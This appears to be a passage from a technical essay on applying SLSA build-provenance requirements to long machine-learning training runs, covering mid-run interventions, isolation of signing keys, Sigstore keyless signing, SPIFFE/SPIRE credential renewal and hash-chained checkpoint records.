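A build that starts with a clean machine and clean files is still unprotected if someone can change it while it runs. Under the last of Level 3's isolation guarantees, a platform must not open services that allow remote influence on a build unless the provenance records every such interaction as an external parameter. SLSA's description of the provenance format is broader. At Level 3, the external parameters must be complete, which means there is "no additional mechanism for an external party to influence the build".

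The rule suits a build that runs unattended, as SLSA version 0.1 assumed in its requirements for scripted and parameterless builds. Training teams, however, watch their runs and intervene when something goes wrong.

### Debugging shells and recorded inputs

The clearest example of remote influence is a debugging shell, which lets a user type commands on the machine where a job is running. CircleCI's *Debug jobs with SSH rerun* describes this feature on a hosted build service. Steps there normally run without anyone typing into them, but a user can rerun a job with SSH, a protocol for logging into remote machines. The connection stays open for one or two hours, depending on the customer's plan. GitLab's *Interactive web terminals* describes a "debug" button on the page of a running job, which only the person who started the job can use. That restriction does not satisfy SLSA's requirements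 because, under SLSA, that person is untrusted. GitLab does not offer the terminal on its hosted service's shared machines, but customers can enable it on their own machines.

To reach Level 3, a platform has to disable shell access to running builds, record everything that passes through the shell, or give jobs with a shell their own builder identifier, which verifiers can refuse. CircleCI comes close to the last option because it provides the shell in a separate rerun. But if someone later reruns a workflow containing that job, the new run also has SSH enabled, even if the project has disabled the feature. An operator would have to make sure that release builds never inherit a shell this way.

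The rule permits an input if the provenance records it. In a GitHub feature request, a user cited SLSA's completeness rule and asked that the external parameters include the values people enter when they start a workflow by hand. Recording only a parameter's name is not enough. According to GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification*, the provenance replaces a hidden variable's value with the word "MASKED". This is sensible for a password, but a verifier cannot check a hidden value that changes the output.

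A build is harder to classify when its own definition enables remote login. SignPath accepts GitHub's hosted machines as Level 3 because they allow no remote connection unless the build definition explicitly enables one. *Debugging using with ssh for Github Actions*, a wiki page for developers of the PyTorch training framework, describes a "Setup SSH" step, included in all the project's Linux workflows, that people on Meta's private network could use to log in. OpenPAI's *How to Debug Jobs* describes a similar option on a machine-learning platform, where the user sets up the login keys when submitting the job.

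SLSA's isolation rule seems to allow a build to open a shell for someone to use while it runs, because the rule bans only influence that the build did not request. But the description of the provenance format suggests otherwise, since a shell is an additional mechanism for influencing the build, whoever asked for it. Until SLSA resolves this, a careful verifier should read the build definition and reject it if it opens a shell. The same applies to a training program with a built-in remote control.

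### What people change during a training run

Engineers often make changes during large training runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data over three months, or 17.3% of all recorded incidents. That is about one restart per 81 jobs across 778,135 jobs, but most of those jobs were probably small. One job on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers were adjusting the training method.

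The table sorts five common interventions by how well SLSA can handle them.

| Intervention | Can a parameter express it? | Can the control plane observe it? | Could a verifier have expected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the learning rate | Yes, as a value and a training step | Only if the change passes through the control plane or a file it fetches | Yes, if the producer announced a schedule or a range |
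| Skipping bad data | Yes, as a list of batches or a rule | Rarely, because the training program chooses what it reads | The rule, but not the particular batches |
| Rolling back to a checkpoint | Yes, as the digest of the checkpoint | Yes at a restart; no if the program reloads the file by itself | That it might happen, but not when |
| Replacing a machine | No need, since the platform makes the change | Yes, because it assigns the machines | Nothing to expect, unless the settings change too |
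| Opening a shell | Only as a transcript | The connection, but not reliably its effects | Only that nobody would open one |

#### Learning rates and data mixtures

Planned changes are easy to declare. For example, the mid-training of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model had four stages, over which the longest text the model could process grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. A producer could declare such stages in advance and run each as a separate build.

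Unplanned changes are the difficulty, and Marin, an open laboratory that publicly documents its training runs, describes several. Its 8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate for the first 3.78 trillion tokens. The team then lowered the rate and added better data because one of its main datasets was running low. When more time became available, the team raised the rate again and switched to a different mixture, and when time ran short, it lowered the rate once more. The phases "were not planned in advance", and the last one used some datasets released after the team first lowered the rate.

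No verifier could have known those values when the run began, because the producer didn't know them either. A verifier could at most expect a procedure, such as every change coming from a particular file in a particular repository. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* link experiments to public discussions and measurements, so outsiders can follow the decisions. This is far more than most developers publish, but the reports are the team's own account, and no control plane generated or signed them.

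#### Skipped data and rollbacks

Teams often intervene after a loss spike, a sudden rise in training error. *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM model had about 20 spikes, and that after each one the team returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had triggered it. The team training another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting. A record of a repair like PaLM's must include both the checkpoint and the skipped batches. The control plane can record which checkpoint it supplies at a restart, but it can record the skipped batches only if the settings list them.

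A rule written in advance is easier to verify than a choice made during the run. In an experiment in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), the training program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average over the last 1,000 steps, and restored an earlier state of the optimizer (the part of the program that updates the weights). A verifier can approve such a rule before the run starts, without knowing which batches it will remove. Skipping only delayed the spikes in that experiment, so a team that skips data by hand may have to do so repeatedly, adding an entry to the record each time.

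Some rollbacks are unrelated to the model's behaviour. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run that ended at step 3,009 with a checkpoint left unreadable by an error during saving, so the next run continued from step 2,909. A verifier who required each run segment to start from the previous segment's last checkpoint would reject this model. A better test is whether the starting checkpoint appears in any earlier segment's provenance, which works only if each segment lists all the checkpoints it saved.

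#### Machines and shells

SLSA lets a platform record its own choices as internal parameters. These are optional, and verifiers need not check them because they already trust the platform. Replacing a failed machine with an identical one fits this category, but moving to different hardware may not. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that a later Marin run moved to an older generation of Google's TPU chips, which required a small change to a memory-saving setting. The platform's operator may choose the chips, but the tenant changed the setting, so the setting belongs among the external parameters.

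Training logs cannot replace records of human intervention. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a move between clusters that halved the number of machine groups working on separate portions of the data. One of the logged error measures then fell noticeably because the software averaged it differently, although the model's behaviour had not changed. Someone checking the logs for tampering could have raised a false alarm.

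A shell session is the hardest intervention to verify. The control plane can log who connected and for how long, but a transcript showing that someone ran "fix.py" is of little use without the file's contents. SLSA warns that lists of commands are impractical to verify because they change with every build.

SLSA also allows a platform to leave out parameters that do not affect the build's behaviour, such as queue priority, after careful analysis of the security impact. On day 47 of the hypothetical 60-day run, staff made it save checkpoints more often. This change is close to the exception, but it determines which checkpoints exist for a later rollback, so recording it is safer.

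### One change recorded in two ways

Suppose staff lower the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0002 on day 12 of the 60-day run. Suppose also that each run segment is a separate build and that the settings are in a version-controlled file.

In the first version, an engineer opens a shell into the running job and enters the new value, and training continues without a pause. When the segment ends, the control plane issues a record based on the file it fetched at the start. In the second version, the engineer edits the file and a colleague approves the change. The control plane then has the job save a checkpoint, stops it, and starts a new segment from that checkpoint with the new settings.

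The identifiers in the table are invented and shortened.

| | Typed into a live shell | Committed to a reviewed file |
|---|---|---|
| External parameters | Repository and path of the settings file | The same |
| Settings revision listed | 4be1, which contains 0.0003 | 4be1 for the old segment, 9d27 for the new one |
| Starting checkpoint listed | a90c | a90c for the old segment, c81f for the new one |
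| Learning rate according to the record | 0.0003 throughout | 0.0003 up to checkpoint c81f, then 0.0002 |
| Who made the change, and why | Absent | In the repository's history, if the engineer gave a reason |

Both records have valid signatures, and the parameters match what a verifier expects, but the first record is wrong, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. If the platform opened the shell, it has also broken the Level 3 rule. The error may outlast the segment, because some training programs save the current learning rate in the checkpoint. The new value then carries over into later segments, whose records still list revision 4be1. Other programs reread the file at the next restart, which restores the old value without anyone deciding to.

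The platform could correct the first record by adding the new value and the training step as an external parameter. The provenance format lets each build type define the structure of its parameters, so a build type for training could include a list of timed changes. This would work for a control that can only set the learning rate, but not for a full shell, for which a verifier has no meaningful expected value.

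A third method, which needs neither the shell nor a restart, is for the training program to check the settings file every few minutes and adopt any new revision. Because the build fetches the file, the revision is a dependency and the remote-influence rule does not apply. SLSA recommends but does not require listing it, so a Level 3 record could list revision 4be1 and omit 9d27. A restart makes the omission less likely because the control plane fetches the new file. SignPath's format for ordinary builds goes further by including the exact revision of the build definition in the external parameters, which must be complete at Level 3.

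### When software makes the change

The rule concerns remote influence and does not mention people, so it also applies to an AI agent that operates a training job from outside. *Your Laptop Is Not a Build System*, a post by the security vendor Edera, criticizes companies for letting agents write, test and modify production code on developers' laptops, which also hold access keys and administrator credentials for clusters. The post promotes Edera's own field and is about ordinary software development, so it is not evidence of how research laboratories run their agents. But an agent with those credentials could restart a training job or change its settings as easily as the developer could.

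How SLSA treats an automated intervention depends on where the software runs. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a training run with automatic rollbacks, which respond only to wide loss spikes because narrow ones often go away without intervention. If the rollback routine is part of the training code, the rollbacks are part of the build and need no external parameters. An agent outside the build that sends the same rollback command is an external party, and a Level 3 platform has to record the command.

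Agents could also make many more changes than people do. An agent that adjusted a setting every hour would make 1,440 changes in 60 days, while the staff of the invented run made three. If each restart takes about an hour, starting a new segment for every change would leave no time for training. The producer would instead have to declare a safe range in advance and let the control plane apply and record each value within it.

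### Urgent repairs

Waiting for a reviewer and restarting the run slow repairs when 2,000 accelerators are idle or, worse, damaging the model. Engineers can fairly object to that delay, but writing the record takes almost no time.

ByteDance's practice of holding less urgent changes until the next interruption is the best practical answer to the second delay. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a system that halts training immediately only for urgent fixes and stores every change so that engineers can trace it later. Most changes to the 60-day run could wait. Even if each of the three settings changes needed its own one-hour restart, together they would use 6,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.2% of the run's total.

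The record can also speed up a repair, because an exact list of recent changes shows engineers what to undo first. When a job fails just after a code change, ByteDance's engineers find it hard to tell whether the code or a machine caused it. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, user code caused 41 of 62 failures from illegal memory access.

The build track does not require review, so one engineer could commit an emergency fix, start the new segment immediately, and have a colleague review the fix afterwards. If the colleague rejected it 12 hours later, the team would return to the checkpoint saved before the change and lose 24,000 accelerator-hours, or 0.8% of the total.

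The objection still partly holds for faults that appear only at full scale, because an engineer cannot reproduce them in a small debugging job. She can still read logs and copies of the job's memory without influencing the build. If she has to type into the live job, the team can treat everything after that point as a debugging session, commit whatever fix she finds, and resume from the last checkpoint saved before she connected. The team loses the session's work, but no released weights depend on it.

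## Keeping signing keys away from the code being built

Recording every change to a run is of little use if the job can sign a different record. A digital signature proves only that the signer had the key. If the tenant's steps can read that key, malicious code in those steps can write provenance that names the approved repository and attach it to any file. It can then sign the forgery, and a verifier cannot tell it from genuine provenance.

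If a platform signs for all its customers with one key, anyone who steals it can forge records for every package built there, from any computer and long after the build job has ended. Level 3 therefore requires the operator to keep the key in a system designed for secrets, and SLSA allows only the build service's own account to use it.

A signature made inside the job still protects the file from an intruder who later gets into the storage but never had access to the job. However, it proves nothing about the code that ran in the job, because that code could have signed anything.

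### Three ways to sign

Suppose a malicious dependency runs during a release build of the small library. The simplest design lets the job sign for itself:

1. The developer stores a private key with the build service, which copies it into each release job.
2. The job builds the library.
3. A last step writes the provenance and signs it with the key.

The dependency runs in step 2, when the key is already on the machine. A record made this way reaches only Level 1, even though it is signed, because Level 2 requires the control plane to generate the provenance.

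A job can avoid holding a permanent key by exchanging a token for a certificate:

1. The platform issues the job an identity token that lists facts such as its repository, commit and run number.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public, and sends the token to a certificate authority.
3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties the public key to those facts.
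4. The job signs the provenance with the private key and attaches the certificate.

The job cannot change the facts in the certificate, but a dependency can copy the token from the machine's memory, as the TanStack malware did, or copy the private key.

In the third design, a separate service signs:

1. The control plane starts the job and keeps its own record of the repository, commit and parameters.
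2. The job builds the library and reports the digest of the output.
3. The service writes the provenance from the control plane's record, adds the digest and signs with a key that was never on the job's machine.

The table shows what the malicious dependency could do in each case.

| | Job holds a key | Job exchanges a token | Separate service signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a false repository | Yes | In the provenance, but not in the certificate | No |
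| Falsify other parameters | Yes | Yes, if the certificate omits them | No |
| Sign after the job has ended | Until verifiers stop trusting the key | Until the certificate expires | No |
| Put malicious code in the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mishaev, who directs engineering for supply-chain security at GitLab, offers a practical test in *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*: a platform is not at Level 3 if a fully compromised job can still sign a trusted attestation. The test covers only signing by the job itself, because a compromised job can always produce a malicious file and wait for the service to sign an accurate record of it.

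### GitHub's attestations and the shared workflow

GitHub's *Artifact attestations* claims that the company's signing feature, used alone, provides Build Level 2. The developer adds one step to a workflow, the file that defines automated jobs. That step exchanges the job's token for a certificate from Fulcio, a certificate authority run by the open-source signing project Sigstore, or from GitHub's own copy of Fulcio.

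Engineer in Tokyo's *Understanding GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a blog post by a contributor to a rival tool, explains why artifact attestations alone do not meet Level 3. The signing step runs on the same virtual machine as the build steps, so the build steps may be able to access the private key. GitHub's verification tool limits the damage by checking the expected repository against the certificate instead of the provenance. Some people call this combination "SLSA Build L2+".

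Even the Level 2 claim depends on that check. SLSA's list of threats includes generating provenance on a machine the adversary controls, and GitHub's signing step does that. The claim is easier to defend if the certificate counts as the provenance, as the blog post suggests, because GitHub and the certificate authority determine its contents.

The certificate contains only a few facts, however. When the post appeared, during the feature's beta test, the certificate left out the values that people enter when they start a workflow. If a training team entered the learning rate and data mixture this way, a verifier would have strong evidence of the repository and commit, but the only evidence of the settings would come from the job itself. Signatures from private repositories also do not appear in a public transparency log, so outsiders cannot check there for unexpected ones.

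For Level 3, GitHub recommends a reusable workflow, a set of jobs in a separate file that many projects can call. When Google (2022) announced a prototype of what became the SLSA GitHub generator, it explained that GitHub starts a new virtual machine for each job and that the calling workflow can affect the reusable one only through the inputs it accepts. A project's maintainer therefore cannot add steps or environment variables to the reusable workflow.

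GitHub's guide puts the build and signing steps in a reusable workflow, which lets an organization require build instructions it has reviewed. However, the guide has no instruction to put building and signing in separate jobs. If both run in one job, the project's own scripts and dependencies still run alongside the signing key.

A GitHub blog post describes a design that leaves the build in the project's workflow and moves only the signing to a shared workflow on another machine. The project passes the file's name and digest to the shared workflow, which signs them. This protects the key better, but the shared workflow will sign any digest it receives. The build job could also restore a poisoned cache, as TanStack's did, so separate signing alone does not meet the Level 3 isolation rules.

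### The SLSA GitHub generator

SLSA's own generator builds and signs on different machines. In the design that Google published:

1. The project's workflow calls the generator's reusable workflow.
2. One virtual machine builds the file and computes its digest.
3. The digest travels to a second machine through a channel that other jobs cannot alter. The file is too large for that channel, so it travels through ordinary storage.
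4. The second machine checks the file against the digest, writes the provenance, exchanges its token for a certificate and signs.

This is still a token exchange, but the token is on a machine where the project's code never runs. According to the generator's documentation, published by SLSA, it meets Level 3 for provenance generation and isolation, but each project must arrange for the provenance to be distributed and verified. The package also includes tools that only sign, for projects whose builds are too complicated for the ready-made builders.

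In SLSA's *Comparison to new GitHub Artifact Attestations*, a discussion among the generator's users and developers, a developer said that GitHub's simpler feature would not count as Level 3 even for a project that took no workflow inputs, because a level applies to a builder and must hold for every project that uses it. Otherwise, verifiers would have to read each project's workflow, which levels are supposed to make unnecessary. Another participant noted that a maintainer could use an unrecorded input to insert code into a build. Verifiers may seldom check such inputs, but investigators need a record of them after an attack.

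SLSA's maintainers say that with a shared workflow "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Consumers no longer have to trust every developer who can edit a project's workflow, but they must trust whoever controls the shared one. A malicious change there would affect every project that calls it. In mid-2024 the generator's documentation still required projects to refer to it by version tag, because the verification tool did not support digests. Someone who controlled the generator's repository could move a tag to different code. Consumers must also trust GitHub to run the workflow as written and issue truthful tokens, and Sigstore to check them.

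The shared workflow helps only if the verifier requires signatures to come from it. GitHub's verification command can enforce this, but a verifier who specifies only the organization will also accept signatures from its less secure workflows. Moving signing into a shared workflow also adds very little security if the same engineers can change both that workflow and the project without review.

### Signing from outside the job

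GitLab's design keeps the token away from the job altogether. According to Mishaev, GitLab's central web application waits until a job has finished, then checks whether it qualifies for an attestation. If it does, the application writes the provenance from the source location, the commit and details of the machine. It then uses the platform's own token to obtain a certificate and signs the provenance.

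Mishaev presents this as GitLab's way of reaching Level 3, but he also lists machines shared between tenants as an obstacle, since containers may retain traces of earlier jobs. He advises teams to move signing out of the job before they attempt hermetic builds. He puts the added time at 30 to 90 seconds per pipeline, or about 15 seconds after tuning, but doesn't describe how GitLab measured it. Ninety seconds would lengthen a five-minute package build by 30%. Adding 90 seconds after each of the 41 segments of the 60-day run would take about an hour in total, and the accelerators would not have to wait for it.

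Tekton Chains is closer to what a training cluster might use. Tekton is an open-source build system that runs on Kubernetes, a program for managing containers across many machines. Tekton's *Supply Chain Security* describes Chains as a separate controller that watches every build on the cluster. When a build finishes, Chains takes a snapshot of its record, converts the snapshot to a format such as SLSA provenance, then signs and stores it.

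Tekton (2023) claimed only Level 2 for this arrangement, although Chains signs from outside the job. Signing outside the job is only one of the Level 3 requirements, and the platform must also prevent build steps from reaching the signing key. SLSA gives the example of a platform that fails to do this because its build steps can break out of their container, even though its control plane generates the provenance correctly.

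FRSCA is a build system based on Chains. Its developers assessed it against SLSA version 0.1 and found that Chains met the requirement for the service to generate the provenance, but they marked the stricter requirement, that tenants must be unable to falsify it, as still in progress. Their verification example refers to a key stored as a secret in the same cluster. Chains can also use an outside key management service, which signs on request without handing over the key. An intruder who took control of Chains could then request signatures on false provenance but could not steal the key.

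Chains signs some information that it does not observe itself. It gathers information from "Result" objects, according to Red Hat's *Using Tekton Chains for OpenShift Pipelines supply chain security*. Alauda's *Core Concepts* lists the result names Chains looks for, including those ending in "IMAGE_DIGEST". The build steps fill in these results, so the tenant supplies the digest of its own output.

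### Why a job may report its own digest

Even at Level 3, SLSA makes an exception that lets the build job fill in the digest, but only the digest. The control plane fills in the parameters, so an attacker who claims the genuine library's digest still gets a record listing her own repository.

On a cluster, a small experiment could likewise report the digest of the main run's checkpoint. The checkpoint would then have two signed records, one with the main run's settings and one with the experiment's. A verifier should look for a record that matches its expectations and ignore the other. If it stopped at the first record, it might reject a genuine model, but it would not accept a false one.

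The signing service could also compute the digest itself. Reading 500 gigabytes of weights at one gigabyte per second takes a little over eight minutes. Computing the digest this way would confirm that the file exists at the location the job reported, but not that training produced it.

### What a training scheduler can observe

On a training cluster, the natural control plane is the scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, which assigns jobs to machines. The user's job usually includes a logging library, a checkpoint writer and a launcher that starts the training program on each machine. These all run with the user's permissions, so in SLSA's terms they are part of the tenant's steps, even if a central team wrote them.

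A signing key in the checkpoint writer would be in the same program as the training code and every library it loads, and any of them could use it to sign a false record. This is a risk even if the writer might seem a convenient place to sign because it handles the weights as it saves them.

Many training jobs also run as root, the administrator account. Root can normally read the memory of every other program on the machine, including the scheduler's agent, which starts jobs there. Moving the key from the training program to the agent would therefore add little protection. Containers can restrict root, but operators sometimes relax those restrictions to give jobs direct access to hardware. The signing service needs its own machine, where users cannot run jobs. An agent should not be able to request signatures for jobs on other machines.

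A scheduler protected in this way has good evidence for some facts about a run and none for others.

| Fact | Evidence outside the job | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | The digest of the image that the scheduler ordered | Root may change the software after the start |
| Command | The text that the user submitted | A script on shared storage may change before it runs |
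| Machines | The scheduler's own assignments | What each machine computed |
| Times | When the scheduler assigned and released the machines | What happened in between |
| Data read | None in the scheduler; a storage service can log the files it sends | Whether the program trained on them, and in what order |
| Loss | None | The value is the job's claim |
| Steps taken | None, though the elapsed time sets a rough limit | The exact number is the job's claim |

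The scheduler should rely on the orders it issued where it can. Reports from an agent, such as the exact second a program stopped, are weaker evidence if the user has root access to the agent's machine.

Outside evidence can still reveal an obviously false report. Suppose a 35-hour segment normally completes 10,000 training steps, or one every 12.6 seconds. If a job reported 10,000 steps after two hours, or one every 0.72 seconds, the control plane could reject the report. It could not detect a job that ran for the full 35 hours and misreported which documents it had used. Storage logs would narrow down which documents the job could have used, but a program can request approved files, discard them and train on data hidden in its own container image. Someone would have to rerun the segment to establish what the job did. The loss of a finished checkpoint is easier to check, because anyone with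 the weights can measure it on a chosen set of test data.

The control plane should not copy unverified loss values and step counts into its own provenance, because its signature would make them look more reliable than they are. The job can instead put them in a second attestation and sign it with its own, weaker identity. SLSA recommends that package registries accept several attestations for one artifact, so both attestations could accompany the same weights.

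The signing service must also handle jobs that crash. A failed package build normally has nothing to release, which is why publication by a failed job was a warning sign at TanStack. In the 60-day run, 40 of the 41 segments end in an interruption, and a job that loses a machine may never reach a final signing step. The checkpoint writer should therefore send each checkpoint's digest to the control plane as soon as it saves the checkpoint. The service can then sign the record after the job has ended, and the next segment can check the checkpoint before loading it.

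## Short-lived certificates and workload identity in long jobs

A signing service needs a credential only when it signs, but the training job needs its own credentials throughout the 60 days to log in to storage for data and checkpoints. Build services tend to use credentials that expire within minutes or hours, so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. A short build may need only one, but a long run has to keep replacing them.

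### Signing with a key that lasts for minutes

Sigstore calls its method keyless signing, though it does use a key. In the token exchange described earlier, the signer, which may be a build job or a control plane, trades an identity token for a certificate from Fulcio and signs with a key it has just created. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this process also leaves entries in two public logs. Fulcio records each certificate it issues in the first log, where identity owners can look for certificates they didn't request. After signing, the signer records the signature and certificate in Rekor, the second log, and obtains a signed statement of the time. It can then discard the private key, which it has held only in memory.

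The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to Evertrust's technical guide to Sigstore. If verifiers rejected expired certificates, as web browsers do, nobody could verify the signature after that. Traditional certificates last for years, and producers have to protect the private key all that time and re-sign every artifact before the certificate expires.

A Sigstore verifier instead checks whether the certificate was valid when the signer used it. Suppose a certificate is valid from 14:00 to 14:10 on 1 March and the timestamp on the signature is 14:03. A user who checks the signature in December will accept it, because 14:03 is within those ten minutes. If a thief copied the private key and signed a malicious file at 15:00, the same check would reject that signature. Sigstore's *Timestamps* recommends timestamping the signature rather than the file, since a file that existed at 14:03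 could still receive a forged signature at 15:00.

The method therefore depends on a trustworthy clock. Sigstore's *Security model*, last edited in May 2022, claims that nobody can tamper with the log's timestamps later. The newer page on timestamps contradicts this for the first version of Rekor, which took the time from its own clock and stored it outside the append-only part of the log. The log's operator could have changed a time without detection. With version 2, signers get the time from a separate timestamp authority, which any organization can operate.

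### What expires during the 60-day run

Keyless signing suits a build that signs once, at its end. A five-minute package build gets a token and a certificate when it finishes, then signs. A 60-day training run can work the same way if the control plane signs the provenance, because the control plane can request a new token and certificate on day 60.

The job's own credentials are the problem. The table shows what would happen if the job had only those it received on day 1.

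| Task | When the job needs a credential | Result with one from day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the code and container image | In the first minutes | Works |
| Stream training data | Throughout the run | Storage refuses requests after the credential expires |
| Save checkpoints to storage | Every hour, for example | Storage refuses the files |
| Sign checkpoints | Every hour, for example | Verifiers reject signatures made after the certificate expired |

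A credential valid for 60 days would avoid these failures, but an intruder who copied it on day 2 could use it for the remaining 58 days from any computer that could reach the storage. Repeatedly renewing a short-lived credential is safer, provided renewal works every time.

### Renewal with SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is a set of open standards for giving running programs an identity, and SPIRE is software that implements them. A SPIRE deployment has a central server, which signs credentials, and an agent on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains how a program, or workload, gets its first certificate:

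1. The agent proves to the server which machine it runs on, for example with a document from the cloud provider or a key held in a security chip.
2. The server gives the agent its own certificate and a list of the identities that programs on that machine may receive, with the conditions for each.
3. A program calls the agent. It needs no password.
4. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up properties such as its user account.
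5. If the properties match an entry on the list, the agent gives the program the certificate for that identity.

Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, gives the example of a payment service that must run on a machine in a particular security group, in a particular Kubernetes namespace, under a particular service account, and in a container started from a particular image. SPIRE can also use information about a Slurm job, so it works with both schedulers mentioned earlier.

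The default lifetimes below come from SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, the agent normally replaces certificates halfway through their lifetime.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Replacement | Number in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload's certificate | 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 2,880 per workload |
| Agent's certificate | 1 hour | Every 30 minutes | 2,880 per machine |
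| Workload's token | 5 minutes | When the program asks for one | 17,280 if the program always needs a valid token |
| Server's signing key | 24 hours | Before it expires | At least 60 |

Over 60 days, a workload that renews its certificate twice an hour makes 2,880 renewals. With one workload on each of its 250 machines, the run needs 720,000 workload renewals, and the agents need another 720,000. Together they average about one request every 3.6 seconds. This load is small, since SPIRE's default limit is 500 certificate requests per second from each network address.

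Reliability matters more, because one machine that can't fetch data may hold up all the others. At each renewal the old certificate has 30 minutes left, and by default the agent waits at most about four minutes between attempts to reach the server, so a brief outage does no harm. But if one workload renewal in a million failed permanently, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such failure in 720,000 renewals would be about 51%.

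The training program must also switch to each new certificate. If it reads its certificate from a file only at startup, it will lose access to storage within the hour, even if SPIRE is working correctly.

An operator worried about longer outages can configure the agent to renew certificates earlier, while at least 24 hours of validity remain. SPIRE then requires a certificate lifetime of at least 36 hours, and the server's signing key must also last longer than its default. A 36-hour certificate renewed every 12 hours needs only 120 renewals in 60 days. However, a thief could use a stolen certificate for up to 36 hours.

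### What a renewal proves

Vega lists continuous verification of every workload's integrity among the design's goals, but at best a renewal shows that a process with the required properties is running on a recognized machine. It doesn't show that the process is the same one that started on day 1, or that nobody has altered it.

If an intruder takes control of the training program five hours into a 35-hour segment and changes its code in memory, the user account, service account and job number stay the same. The container image identifier also stays the same, because it records what the container started from, not what is in its memory now, so the remaining 60 renewals in that segment all succeed.

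Some renewals may not check the process again. The agent examines a process when the process calls it, and SPIFFE's interface for workloads can then deliver later certificates over the same open connection. A process that keeps the connection open for 35 hours may therefore be examined only once. SPIFFE also has a related interface through which one trusted program requests credentials for others. Under SPIFFE's rules for that interface, the result of an examination holds until the process ends or someone has the agent repeat it.

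Machines have a similar gap. Some proofs of a machine's identity are safe to use only once. A join token, for example, is a secret that expires as soon as the SPIRE agent has used it. SPIRE therefore lets agents renew their certificates without repeating the proof. To renew, an agent shows only that it holds the previous key, which an intruder with root access to the machine may have copied.

The identity also describes a role, which several processes can fill. This is useful after a fault, because the restarted program gets the same identity as the one that failed. But an engineer's debugging job may get it too, if it runs under the same account from the same image and those are the only conditions. A separate entry for each run segment, tied to its job number, would prevent this, but the operator would have to replace the entry at each of the 40 restarts.

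Stricter checks on the machine narrow the gap further. Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* describes a product that runs an agent inside each virtual machine. Software outside the virtual machine confirms that it launched that machine and supplies digests of the kernel and the initial files it loaded. An entry can then require an exact boot image. This is the vendor's own account, and even if the product works as described, the digests only identify what started, so they can't show what an intruder did afterwards. Rebuilding the environment every five days, as suggested earlier, would at least repeat the identity check on every machine 11 times during the run.

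### Linking each checkpoint to the last

Signed checkpoints link the weights from one save to the next, which certificate renewals can't do. Suppose the run saves a checkpoint every hour, for a total of 1,440. For each one, the control plane signs a record that contains the checkpoint's number and digest, the settings revision, and the digest of the previous record. The identifiers below are invented and shortened.

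| | Record 699 | Record 700 | Record 701 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the checkpoint | 3f1a | b27e | 90d4 |
| Digest of the previous record | e510 | 6c8b | 14fa |
| Digest of this whole record | 6c8b | 14fa | d3e7 |

If an intruder later replaces checkpoint 700 in storage, its digest no longer matches b27e. If she can also get signatures in the control plane's name, she can write a new record 700, but its digest will differ from 14fa, so record 701 will no longer match it. To hide the change, she would have to replace all 741 records from 700 to 1,440, and accurate timestamps would show that she made them after the originals. If someone had falsified the times, the links would still protect the order of the records.

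After a rollback, two records link to the same predecessor. A verifier can start from the final weights, follow the links backwards and ignore the abandoned branch.

The chain does not prove that training led from one checkpoint to the next. An intruder inside the running program can alter the weights before the program saves them, and the altered checkpoint will still receive a correct record and fit the chain. Detecting the change would require a rerun like those described earlier, though with hourly records each rerun would need only 2,000 accelerator-hours.

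If the control plane signs through Sigstore, each record needs its own token, certificate and log entry. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the same pattern for finished models, with a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Competitors could tell from the run's 1,440 entries in the public log when it began and how often it saved. A private log would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't inspect it.

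### Authorities, identities and logs that change during the run

SPIRE's server replaces its signing key at least 60 times in 60 days. In a planned replacement, an operator adds the new key to the trust bundle, the list of keys that programs accept, before signing with it. The operator can later mark the old key as tainted and remove it. SPIFFE's interface sends the new list to connected programs, so a training program that applies these updates keeps working. If the storage service also uses SPIRE, a program that loaded the list only once, on day 1, will reject that service's certificates within a day or two.

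A machine that has been out of contact for too long may no longer be able to authenticate the server. By default, the agent does not re-establish trust automatically, so someone has to do it by hand. This could delay the use of a spare machine that has been switched off for weeks.

The rotation also makes SPIFFE certificates poorly suited to signatures that must last. By day 60, the trust bundle will probably no longer contain the key that signed a certificate from day 3. A verifier would need an archived copy of the old bundle and reliable evidence of when the signer used the certificate. Sigstore accepts SPIFFE credentials as proof of identity, so a control plane can use one to get a signing certificate from Fulcio that verifiers can still check after the run.

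Revoking an identity can stop future access sooner than the company can determine what an intruder has already done with it. Suppose the company learns on day 40 that an intruder has had access to the run's identity since day 30. Deleting the identity's entry from the SPIRE server stops the server from issuing new certificates, but the last one may remain valid for up to an hour. The operator can also ban a machine's agent, which prevents the agent from proving its identity to the server again.

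In such an emergency, tokens can remain valid after certificates have been replaced. SPIRL's *signing key rotation* describes a commercial identity service in which certificates across a fleet renew within minutes after an operator taints a key. Tokens already issued stay valid until they expire, after 24 hours by default. SPIRE's tokens expire after five minutes by default, which leaves much less time for misuse.

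None of these steps invalidates the signatures from days 30 to 40, which still pass verification because their timestamps fall within their certificates' lifetimes. Sigstore leaves the handling of compromised accounts to the identity provider and the verifier's policy. The company has to tell verifiers to accept that identity's signatures only from before day 30, then resume training from a checkpoint saved before that day.

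Sigstore has such a rule built in for the keys of its own services, which it distributes through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering trusted keys and software updates. TUF can require signatures from several keyholders, for example three of five, before it accepts a new top-level key. It can also mark a key as compromised from a certain time, so that earlier signatures remain valid.

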